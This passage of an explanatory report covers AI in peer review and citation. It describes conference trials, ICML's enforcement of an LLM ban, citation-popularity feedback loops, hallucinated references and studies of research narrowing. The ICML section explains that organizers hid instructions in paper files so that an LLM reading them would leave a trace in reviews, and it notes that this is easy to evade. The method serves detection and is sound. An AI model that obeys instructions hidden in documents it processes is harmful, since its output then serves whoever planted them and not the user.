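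For error correction, the leniency may matter more than any favoritism, because weak papers most need a critical reviewer. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself. Like Alharbi's models, it gave nearly all papers about the same score (between 6 and 7), whatever their quality. The AI-assisted reviews from the conference tracked quality better, perhaps because many reviewers made their own judgments and used AI for the writing. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o.

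Sharma and colleagues also studied the summaries that area chairs write when they recommend decisions. At ICLR 2025, about half of these summaries showed AI involvement. When reviewers' scores were equal, papers with AI-assisted summaries had about 24 percent higher odds of acceptance. But when GPT-4o was given the same reviews for a sample of 230 papers, it would have accepted only 19 percent, while the chairs accepted 47 percent. So the chairs were probably not just following an AI's recommendation. They may have used AI more often for acceptances, which take less argument to justify.

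### What random assignment adds

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Suppose half of all reviewers are generous and give every paper a 6, while the other half are strict and give every paper a 4. If 60 percent of the generous reviewers and 20 percent of the strict ones use AI, AI-assisted reviews will average 5.5 and other reviews about 4.7. The gap is about 0.8 points, even though using AI changes nobody's score. Emi found that reviews with more AI text had higher scores and concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their judgment, but the same result could appear if generous reviewers were more likely to use AI.

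Random assignment solves this problem. If a lottery decides which reviewers get an AI tool, both groups will contain about the same proportions of generous, experienced, tired and careless reviewers. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must then come from the tool. Observational studies can adjust only for differences that researchers thought of and measured.

In 2025, ICLR ran a randomized trial of an AI tool that commented on reviews people had already written. The reviewers decided whether to change anything. Baumann and colleagues report that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 27 percent of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, the revisions made the reviews longer, and blinded evaluators found them more informative.

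Some reviewers would have revised their reviews anyway, so the 27 percent figure doesn't measure the tool's effect alone. A more informative review can also be wrong, since a reviewer may explain a mistaken objection in greater detail. The trial is good evidence that reviewers will act on AI comments, but weaker evidence that doing so helps them find more errors.

### ICML's two policies

Whether reviewers should use AI at all is more controversial. ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025. In its surveys of past reviewers, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred allowing some use (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The surveys were small, with 150 and 74 responses, but they suggested that either rule would alienate many people, so ICML adopted two policies for 2026.

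Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use LLMs at all. Under the permissive policy, they could ask an LLM to explain the paper, find related work and polish their writing, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft a review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, as they did for 29 percent of papers, but those who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it themselves.

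To enforce the ban, the organizers hid instructions in the papers' files that could leave a trace in a review if the reviewer gave the file to an LLM. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that these instructions exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. Kim and colleagues later reported that the rejections stemmed from violations by 398 reviewers, who were serving under a requirement that submissions supply reviewers from among their authors.

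The method was built to avoid false accusations, and a person checked every case. It caught mainly careless users, and the organizers acknowledged that reviewers could easily get around it. The 506 were about 5 percent of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban. In an anonymous survey after the conference that excluded people already caught, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited. Many blamed their workload or said they did not know where the limits were.

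The organizers said they were punishing broken promises, not judging the quality of the reviews. That is a reasonable way to protect trust, but it does little directly for error correction, because a reviewer who secretly used AI may have found a real flaw that an honest reviewer missed. ICLR's approach in 2026 was closer to correcting errors. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, reviewers there risked losing their own papers for false claims, invented references or signs of careless LLM use.

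### Similar scores under both policies

ICML also used its two policies for a randomized trial. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors agreed to either policy, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the moved papers and 26.5 percent of the rest. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale.

A second comparison randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were willing to follow either one. On the 940 papers that had at least one of these reviewers under each policy, average scores were again almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5 to 7 percent longer. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher in the comparison of papers but not in the comparison of reviewers, and the extra length could explain about half of that small difference.

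This trial tested the effect of permitting AI use, not the effect of AI use itself. Among the papers moved to the conservative policy, Pangram's classifier labeled 59 percent of a sample of reviews as human-written, compared with 37 percent under the permissive policy. So the policy changed whether AI was involved in only about 22 of every 100 reviews. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.1 points, the permissive policy would raise the average by only about 0.02, which is less than the trial's margin of error of about 0.04. The results are therefore compatible with the modest leniency that Sharma and colleagues observed. But they suggest that a conference that switches from a ban to limited permission, with similar compliance, won't see much change in its average scores.

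Average scores also don't show whether reviewers became more accurate. If AI help led reviewers to reject ten more flawed papers and ten more sound ones, and to accept twenty they would otherwise have rejected, the acceptance rate would stay the same. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier test at a major machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The ICML trial had no such test, so it can't show whether either policy made the conference better at catching mistakes.

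### Trials of the tools themselves

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment should show more about what happens when reviewers use AI. NeurIPS built an LLM into its reviewing website and recruited volunteer reviewers and authors. For each paper, a reviewer is randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no AI help, open-ended use of the LLM, or use with more structured guidance. Area chairs who don't know the condition then assess the reviews. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results yet.

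This design improves on ICML's in two ways. Because the lottery runs separately for each paper, researchers can compare the same person's reviews with and without help. NeurIPS also records all participants' conversations with its LLM, so researchers can see whether someone asked it to explain a theorem or to write the criticism. Reviewers in the unassisted condition could still break the rules and use an outside LLM, which would shrink the measured difference between the conditions. Participants are volunteers, so people who distrust AI may have stayed away.

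Area chairs' assessments have the same weakness as other ratings. EMNLP, a language-technology conference, is examining accuracy more directly by comparing several AI reviewing systems for usefulness and factual accuracy, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026). Authors see the AI reviews only after they finish responding to the human ones. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has tested several AI reviewers on judging whether papers' claims are sound, and Kim and colleagues report that it is now deploying one.

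## How AI changes what gets cited

Researchers find much of the earlier work in their field by following citations. AI now influences those citations, because authors ask it which papers to cite and sometimes let it write the sentences that cite them.

### How popularity can feed on itself

Well-cited papers attract more citations even without AI. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, a name that Merton gave it in 1968. AI tools could strengthen it through a citation feedback loop:

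1. A paper with many citations appears more often in the text that LLMs train on, and search engines that count citations rank it higher.
2. AI tools that rely on their training or on those search results suggest the paper more often.
3. Authors who accept the suggestions cite it more.
4. The new citations enter the next model's training text and the next search ranking, and the cycle repeats.

The strength of the loop depends on how steeply new citations rise with existing ones. Suppose two equally good papers have A and B citations, and the first paper's share of new citations is

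$$\frac{A^{\gamma}}{A^{\gamma}+B^{\gamma}}$$

If γ is 1, new citations are proportional to current counts. If one paper has 100 citations and its rival has 10, the first gets 91 percent of the new ones. After another 990 citations, the totals are 1,000 and 100 on average. If γ is 1.3, the first paper's share starts at 95 percent and keeps rising, assuming each paper always receives its expected share. Another 990 citations then bring the totals to about 1,073 and 27, and the second paper's total would never pass about 102.

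The value 1.3 is an illustration, not an estimate, and AI would affect only some citations. If a quarter of new citations followed the steeper rule and the rest followed current counts, the first paper's initial share would be 92 percent.

A preference for well-cited papers can be useful, because citation counts carry some information about quality and a newcomer to a field usually needs to know its famous papers. But the loop damages error correction when a paper's count is high because it was published earlier. The formula contains no term for the evidence, so a later, better study would get the same small share of citations whether it confirmed the first paper or contradicted it. Citation counts also never fall, and citing a paper to dispute it raises its count.

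### Famous papers are easier to reproduce

An LLM without web access can suggest only papers it encountered in training. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 did not exist. Among the references to real papers, accuracy correlated with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (0.75). Accuracy began to improve noticeably at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word.

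This supports the first link in the loop only indirectly. Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training text, which outsiders can't observe. GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to list, so the experiment shows that it garbles less-cited papers more often, but not how often it omits them.

Giving an AI tool web access may not stop it from favoring highly cited papers. *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023), an early warning about the Matthew effect in AI, points out that Google Scholar gives priority to highly cited articles in its results. A tool that takes the top results from such a search engine would inherit its ranking, even if the tool added no bias of its own.

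### Which papers models suggest

The second link has the best evidence. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. GPT-4o had no search tool, and only 43 percent of its references matched a real work. About 90 percent of the matches were among the top 10 percent most-cited papers in their field and year. Over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, more than twice the share in the papers' actual reference lists. An earlier experiment with GPT-4 and machine-learning papers, by Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, also suggested that the model favors highly cited work.

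The suggestions were about as close in subject to each paper as its real references were, although only 9 percent of the matched ones appeared in that paper's own list. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) mentions work by Yifan Tian and colleagues, who found that LLM recommendations lean towards incremental research and away from highly disruptive research. A paper that overturns an accepted result would usually count as highly disruptive.

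Part of this popularity gap could come from poor recall. If GPT-4o garbles references to obscure papers, those papers drop out of the matched references, which then skew toward famous ones. Better search tools would fix the garbled references but not a preference for certain papers.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of papers to cite from, to separate which papers the models prefer from which they remember. The researchers collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic and drew random lists of 30. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews or position pieces, citing at most ten papers from each list. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers made up the authors, shuffled the publication years, and hid the venues and citation counts.

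If the models had chosen at random, the twelve most-cited papers would have received 15.6 percent of the citations. They received 23 to 30 percent, depending on the model. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper appeared in about 30 lists. The models also tended to cite the same papers. The average correlation between their preferences was 0.65, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company.

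Asking several models instead of one removes only part of the excess overlap between reference lists. Combining all eleven models equally removed 28 percent of it. The best combination removed 45 percent when tested on prompts that had not influenced the choice of models, mainly because it dropped the eight models that concentrated their citations most.

Human experts showed no comparable preference. Eight of them chose papers from 53 of the same lists, and their twelve most-cited papers received 18.9 percent of the citations, compared with 18.7 percent for random choice on those lists. One person did 41 of the 53 lists, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. But the lack of any visible pattern is more striking because one person's consistent tastes should have made the choices more repetitive.

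This experiment shows that models can narrow citations without seeing any sign of popularity. It does not show that the papers they favored were already the most cited. Those papers tended to be about core methods or theory, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned this preference from past citations or from the way citable papers are written. Either way, hiding citation counts from an AI tool would not remove the preference. A shared preference for core methods could still harm error correction, because a method's failures often come to light in applied work.

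### Fewer citations that disagree

Authors also use citations to say what they think of earlier work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested whether LLMs use citations for the same purposes as people. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 language-technology conferences and removed about 64,000 citing sentences, one at a time. Six LLMs then filled each gap with a new sentence containing the same number of references. The models were given the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading and basic information about the paper. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not recall the missing text.

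Another LLM labeled each human and AI sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. In one gap, the human author had written that LLMs fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe. GPT-5.1 filled the gap by citing a different paper and writing that LLMs can develop this ability.

Of the citations people wrote, 19 percent were contrasting, 21 percent supporting and 60 percent mentioning. All six models produced fewer contrasting citations than people did, and five produced more supporting ones.

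| Author of the sentence | Contrasting citations | Human contrasts that stayed contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

Where people had disagreed with earlier work, the models wrote a supporting sentence 12.5 to 31.1 percent of the time. Where people had supported it, the models wrote a contrasting sentence only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of the time.

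Guessing by the models doesn't explain the drop in contrasts. A model that can't tell what the missing sentence said does best by choosing the most common type, a neutral mention, but that would reduce both contrasts and supporting citations, and supporting citations rose. Bias in the LLM that labeled the sentences doesn't explain the result either. Three people labeled a small sample of GPT-5.1's sentences and the originals, and by majority vote they found that contrasts fell from 26 to 18 percent and support rose from 37 to 55 percent.

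Web search did not raise GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations. In a sample where a third of the human citations were contrasting, the model's share was 10.9 percent without search and 10.2 percent with it. Giving it the full paragraph and the paper's abstract also made little difference.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and even GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are about a year old. Newer models may do better, since DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to the human share of contrasting citations, but GPT-5.1 had the highest share of supporting citations of all six models (41 percent). The experiment also measures what a model writes by default, whereas an author with a specific objection would presumably tell the model about it.

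### Why disagreement needs citations

Readers learn from a contrasting citation that the cited paper may be wrong. Suppose 19 percent of the papers that cite a doubtful claim dispute it. Someone who reads five of them at random has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one objection. If the share falls to 11 percent, the chance is 44 percent. The criticism still exists, but fewer people come across it, which weakens what Longino calls uptake.

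This example overstates the effect, because Liu and colleagues' "contrasting" category includes citations to competing methods that the new paper improves on, as well as accusations of error. Such citations are common in this field, and losing some of them would do less harm than losing reports of failed replications.

The models also differed from people in which papers they cited. When people wrote contrasting citations, the works they cited were on average 2.25 years old and had 322 citations, compared with 2.93 years and 583 citations for supporting citations. This makes sense, since evidence against an established claim is usually newer and less famous than the claim. In contrasting citations, however, the models cited works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people cited. Some of that gap arose because the models' training data ended before the latest papers appeared. But when the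 researchers counted only works from before 2024, the gap was still largest for contrasting citations.

Models also cited more popular work than people did, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.5 when comparing citations of the same type. The gap was largest for citations that supported a claim. It was much smaller for contrasting citations, where Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose less popular work than people did.

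AI citations might improve error correction in one respect, by showing researchers work by people they don't know. A group that mostly cites its friends can miss criticism from outside. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linked by the papers they had written together. Human authors were on average 3.40 links from the authors they cited, and the models' choices were 3.65 to 3.89 links away. Between 7 and 10 percent of human citations were to the citing author or a direct collaborator, compared with at most 1.6 percent for any model. However, Liu and colleagues could trace only about a quarter of the human citations through the network, and researchers often cite collaborators because they know that work best.

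### References that do not exist

LLMs can also invent references, which makes a claim look supported by evidence that doesn't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

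The researchers searched for each cited title in two large databases, removed items that weren't academic works, corrected titles that software had misread, and looked up any that were still unmatched on Google Scholar. Some references had no match even before LLMs, because authors make typing mistakes and databases have gaps. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 0.5 percent of references had no match before and 0.9 percent have none now, a million references contain about 4,000 hallucinated citations. This method estimates the total without identifying which references are fake.

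By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues projected 146,932 hallucinated citations in these four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

The estimate is less exact than it looks because it depends on the baseline. If authors had become sloppier for other reasons, or had cited more obscure sources, AI would not be responsible for some of the excess. But the excess was higher in arXiv subfields where more authors seemed to write with LLMs (a correlation of 0.44), which supports AI as the main cause. The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only titles that don't exist and misses real papers cited for claims they don't support.

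The fake references were spread over many papers, which makes them harder to deal with than if they came from a few careless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers in which a few references (up to 10 percent) had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the affected papers therefore look normal, and a referee would have to check individual references to notice the problem.

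Journals rarely seem to check that cited papers exist. Researchers who followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated citations were still there. That is discouraging, because looking up a title takes a minute and no expertise. The figure covers only papers that a journal published, so it doesn't show how many others editors rejected. Journals could automate the check at submission, but it would not catch subtler errors.

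Many fake references credit real researchers with papers they did not write, and these researchers tend to be prominent already. Those whom Zhao and colleagues could identify had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than researchers named in comparable real references.

### When models agree on a reference

People who use AI to find references can filter out many fakes by asking more than one model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested this with ten small and mid-sized models, none of which could search the web. The models produced 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and software checked these against three databases. The share of references that failed the check ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

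"Fabricated" is too strong a word for many of these failures. More than half were near matches to a real paper. Another AI system searched the web for 75 near matches from the audit and confirmed 71. Counting near matches as real lowers the failure rates to between 9 and 24 percent.

Agreement was a good way to filter out made-up titles. Titles that only one model gave matched a real paper 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for titles from two models and 95.6 percent for titles from three or more. Asking the same model three times also worked fairly well, since 88.9 percent of the titles that appeared at least twice were real.

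Although much evidence shows that models share errors, two models rarely invent the same fake title, because a fake title can take countless forms. A planted flaw is the same for every model, so they can all miss it. Agreement between models is therefore strong evidence that a paper exists, but much weaker evidence that it is sound or the right one to cite.

The filter could also strengthen the feedback loop. The real papers that the models listed had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields as a whole. Keeping only the titles that three models all list removes most of the fakes, but probably also removes less famous real papers, because fewer models will have learned their details. Looking up each title in a database would remove fakes without losing those papers.

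More accurate models aren't necessarily less biased towards famous papers. In Naser's audit, the two GPT-5 models made the fewest errors and named the most highly cited papers. In the masked-citation experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 had the largest popularity gaps, although DeepSeek's references matched real papers most often. If developers judge progress only by how many references are real, they could make fake citations rare while the same few papers receive ever more of the real ones.

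### Whether the loop closes

There is good evidence that models suggest highly cited papers, and some evidence, though not conclusive, that this comes from their training. There is less evidence that these suggestions affect what published papers cite, or that those citations affect what the next model suggests. No study appears to have observed the whole loop in real science.

The closest evidence that AI suggestions reach published reference lists comes from the audit by Zhao and colleagues. They looked at the real references in papers that also contained hallucinated ones, because whoever wrote those papers had probably taken other suggestions from AI too. These real references favored more productive and influential researchers than the references in papers without hallucinations, matched on date, field and length of reference list. But the comparison did not match papers on experience,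 and researchers who cited nonexistent papers were much less experienced. On arXiv, they had 62 percent fewer earlier publications than comparable authors. Newcomers may cite famous researchers more because they know fewer others.

However, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who use LLMs cite a broader range of work. These authors may reject the obvious suggestions, or use AI mostly to find papers they don't already know.

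Researchers could use a new model's release to test the third link. They could list the papers that the model suggests most and pair each with a paper of the same age, field and citation count that it rarely suggests. If the first group began to gain citations faster than the second only after the release, and mainly in fields where many authors use LLMs, the suggestions would probably be the cause. Repeating the test with the next model would show whether the papers that gained citations were also suggested more often.

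Fake references might also create a feedback loop. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but that seem not to exist. Their method accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have missed a fake reference that enough authors had copied. They also warn that future models will learn today's hallucinated citations because developers train on the same open collections, but they did not test this.

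Simulations can repeat the cycle, but those so far leave out part of it. In *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025), simulated authors build a citation network, and gaps between countries widen when a country's chance of a new citation grows with the number of papers it already has. That rule is built in, so the result shows what cumulative advantage would do but doesn't measure how strong it is. *Science Utopia?* adds accepted papers to the literature its simulated researchers can cite, but its yearly cycle doesn't retrain the underlying LLM on the researchers' citations.

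Alemohammad and colleagues more closely simulated a literature increasingly written by AI. They ran their citation task for twelve rounds with eight of the models, adding 120 model-written papers to the collection after each round. Being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear in later lists, so, as they point out, this was not a citation feedback loop. The models still became more likely to cite an original human-written paper when it appeared in a list, and the average rate rose from 33 to 63 percent. But the originals appeared less often over time, and their share of all citations fell from 100 to 15.6 percent.

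## Large-scale studies of whether research is narrowing

If AI tools steer many researchers towards the same hypotheses and references, published research should gradually narrow. Two very large studies looked for this in 2026. One found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics than other research, and the other found little sign that science had narrowed since LLMs arrived. Both can be right, because they studied different kinds of AI, compared different groups of papers and measured different things.

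### Mostly AI from before LLMs

The larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them.

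They trained a small language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts. The positive examples were papers from AI journals and conferences, and the negative ones were a random sample of other papers. Experts then labeled 1,320 papers, and the model's labels matched theirs well (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

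Few of these papers provide much evidence about LLMs. ChatGPT was available for little more than two of the 45 years, and the most common methods were older kinds of machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images. A chemist who asked ChatGPT for a hypothesis and didn't mention it would be counted as not using AI. Hao and colleagues report that their early results for the LLM period are consistent with those from previous decades. But they mainly studied AI used as a research instrument, which could narrow research for different reasons than AI used as an adviser.

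### The gains for individual scientists

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used AI could expect to lead a project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

AI did not necessarily cause these gains, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. Prolific scientists were also more likely to be classified as AI users, because Hao and colleagues' career analysis counted anyone who had published an AI paper. Suppose half of all scientists write 5 papers and half write 50, and every paper has a 2 percent chance of using AI. The AI users would average about 44 papers and everyone else about 18, even if AI did not increase anyone's output. The gap that Hao and colleagues found persisted among scientists with similar early careers,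 so selection is probably not the whole explanation, but those scientists can still differ in ambition or funding.

### Measuring the range of topics

To compare topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. For a sample of n papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, they found the average position c and measured the distance from there to the most remote paper. They called this distance the sample's knowledge extent:

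$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{KE}=\max_{i}\,\lVert p_i-c\rVert$$

In each field, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers, compared how much ground each set covered, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. AI papers covered less ground in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. They were also spread less evenly over topics and tended to cluster where data were plentiful.

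The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%" goes further than the measurement, which compares two groups of papers and does not track science over time. When one biologist publishes an AI paper, other biologists still study remote topics, so biology as a whole narrows only if AI draws people away from those topics. That is plausible, given the career rewards and the appeal of large datasets, but the 4.63% figure doesn't measure it.

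Some of the difference may also come from how the papers were chosen. AI papers share a method, and their abstracts describe it in similar words. Papers that all use X-ray crystallography would probably cover a narrower range of topics than a random sample of chemistry papers. Comparing AI papers with papers that use other popular methods would show whether AI research is unusually narrow.

### Citing the same paper but not each other

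The study's other main finding bears more directly on error correction. Hao and colleagues measured how often the papers that cite a given work also cite one another, and found that this engagement was 22 percent lower among papers citing AI work. They calculated engagement by dividing the number of citations among the papers by the maximum possible number, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n papers. For example, ten papers could have up to 45 citations among them. If they would normally have nine, a 22 percent drop would leave about seven.

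Researchers who build on the same work are well placed to notice its flaws. If they don't read each other's papers, one team may discover that a tool fails on certain data while another keeps using it on such data.

The drop could have a less worrying cause. The papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those citing other work, perhaps because people in many specialties can use the same method. For example, a cardiologist and a plant biologist who use the same image classifier have little reason to cite each other.

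Hao and colleagues suspect that some of these researchers are unknowingly duplicating work. Among 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same work, pairs with no citation between them were usually further apart in topic, but the closest of them were 76.5 percent closer than the closest pairs with a citation. This is weaker evidence of duplication than it seems, because there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer.

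### Testing for a break after 2022

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analyzed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They didn't try to identify which authors had used AI. Instead, they checked whether trends changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as they should have if LLMs were changing science as a whole.

They described each paper by how often it uses each of several million terms. To compare two papers with term frequencies P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance:

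$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}\,,\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. For example, if one paper's terms are half "tumor" and half "mouse", and another's are half "tumor" and half "laser", their distance is about 0.71. Real papers use so many different terms that two random papers hardly overlap, and typical distances are around 0.98. A field's topic diversity in a given year is the average distance over 100,000 random pairs of papers.

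The researchers then fitted a line that could change slope in 2022:

$$D_t=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(t-2015)+\beta_2\,\max(0,\;t-2022)+\text{error}$$

Here D is topic diversity, β₁ is its yearly change up to 2022, and β₂ is how much that yearly change shifted afterwards. A negative β₂ means diversity began to fall faster or rise more slowly. Because the study tested five disciplines, it required a p-value below 0.01.

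| Discipline | Yearly change to 2022 (thousandths) | Yearly change after 2022 (thousandths) | p-value for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 | 0.013 |
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 | 0.009 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 | 0.031 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 | 0.36 |

Research diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell much more in computer science, but that decline began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after its release. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers converging on topics such as deep learning. So AI may well have narrowed computer science by becoming its most popular research topic, even though LLMs did not speed up the decline.

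Much of the growing similarity among papers in the health and life sciences came from standard publishing text, such as copyright licenses, ethics statements and lists of who did what. When the researchers compared papers by all their words, diversity fell more than four times as fast after 2022 as before. After they removed 105 phrases of this kind from the comparison of terms, neither field had a significant break in the trend in 2022.

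### How firm is the result for medicine?

The biomedical result is less settled than the others. The phrases removed as boilerplate include "statistical analysis", "study design" and "quality control", which also appear in descriptions of research. If more papers were converging on the same methods, removing these phrases would hide some of that convergence. Bekkerman and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but think the remaining decline comes from boilerplate they missed.

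Their further tests also leave room for doubt. In the health sciences, a Bayesian comparison favored a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one. When they moved the break to 2023, the shift became significant (p = 0.002), which they attribute to the time biomedical papers take to appear. An effect of LLMs on the choice of topic should be similarly delayed, because a study planned with ChatGPT in 2023 might not be published until 2025. However, most of the evidence comes from a single year, since the Bayesian comparison was inconclusive without the 2025 data.

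A break test also works best for sudden changes. LLM use has spread gradually, so its effects may build up slowly, and the test had only three years of data after 2022. If older AI methods were already narrowing a field in 2018, their effect would be part of the earlier trend, so the test could not detect it. Bekkerman and colleagues say that their analyses limit how large a faster decline could be but do not rule one out.

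The data may have ended too soon to capture AI's effect on mathematics. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) examines a surge of mathematics preprints in 2026, the year AI began resolving many famous open problems.

### What an average can miss

The average distance between papers is a poor test of whether rare topics survive. Suppose two papers have distance 0 if they are on the same topic and 1 if they are not, and a field has ten large topics, each with 9.9 percent of its papers, and a hundred rare ones, each with 0.01 percent. The average distance is 0.902. If everyone abandons the rare topics and spreads evenly over the large ones, the average falls only to 0.900, although 100 of the 110 topics have disappeared. In real data the fall would be even smaller, because papers on the same topic also differ in most of their terms.

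This may do no harm if the rare topics were dead ends, but continental drift was once a rare topic too.

Knowledge extent has the opposite weakness because it depends on the most remote paper in each sample. It would stay the same if 999 papers crowded onto one topic and one stayed far away. The evenness of the spread, which Hao and colleagues also measured, is therefore a useful addition.

A field-wide average can also hide a real difference between AI papers and the rest. If 2 percent of papers use AI, one random pair in 2,500 will consist of two AI papers. Even if those pairs were 5 percent closer than other pairs, the field's average distance would fall by only about 0.00002, far too little for the break test to detect.

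Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found a change that averages could easily miss. They searched 26,000 papers in eight fields for passages that closely resembled a passage in recent work. Two passages matched if they had similar embeddings and shared at least six distinctive terms but no five consecutive words, which excluded direct copying. They compared every paper with the same number of earlier papers, so growth in the literature alone could not increase the number of matches.

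In 2015–2020, an average of 0.43 percent of a paper's text matched recent work. By 2025 the share had tripled to 1.34 percent, and a quarter of papers had at least one match. An LLM judged that 614 of the matched pairs made essentially the same scientific claim, and there were 3.55 times as many such pairs per year in 2021–2025 as in 2015–2020. Only 5.3 percent of matched pairs of papers had a detectable citation between them, so some of the repetition may have been unknowing.

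LLMs cannot have started this rise, because it began in 2021. They may have sped it up, as Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest, but the study doesn't separate their effect from other causes. Nearly 99 percent of the text in 2025 still had no match, so the rise is compatible with a stable average distance.

### More papers, weaker signals and wider reading

A third large study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), followed individual authors as they began to use LLMs. It analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, and dated each author's adoption of LLMs from their first abstract whose word choices resembled text rewritten by GPT-3.5.

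Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting LLMs, authors posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted them. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, at 43 to 89 percent, probably because LLMs saved them more time on writing in English. Lasting differences in talent cannot explain the gains, because the study compares the same people before and after adoption. But the researchers acknowledge that they date each author's adoption by a paper, which makes the recorded date more likely to fall at the start of a productive spell.

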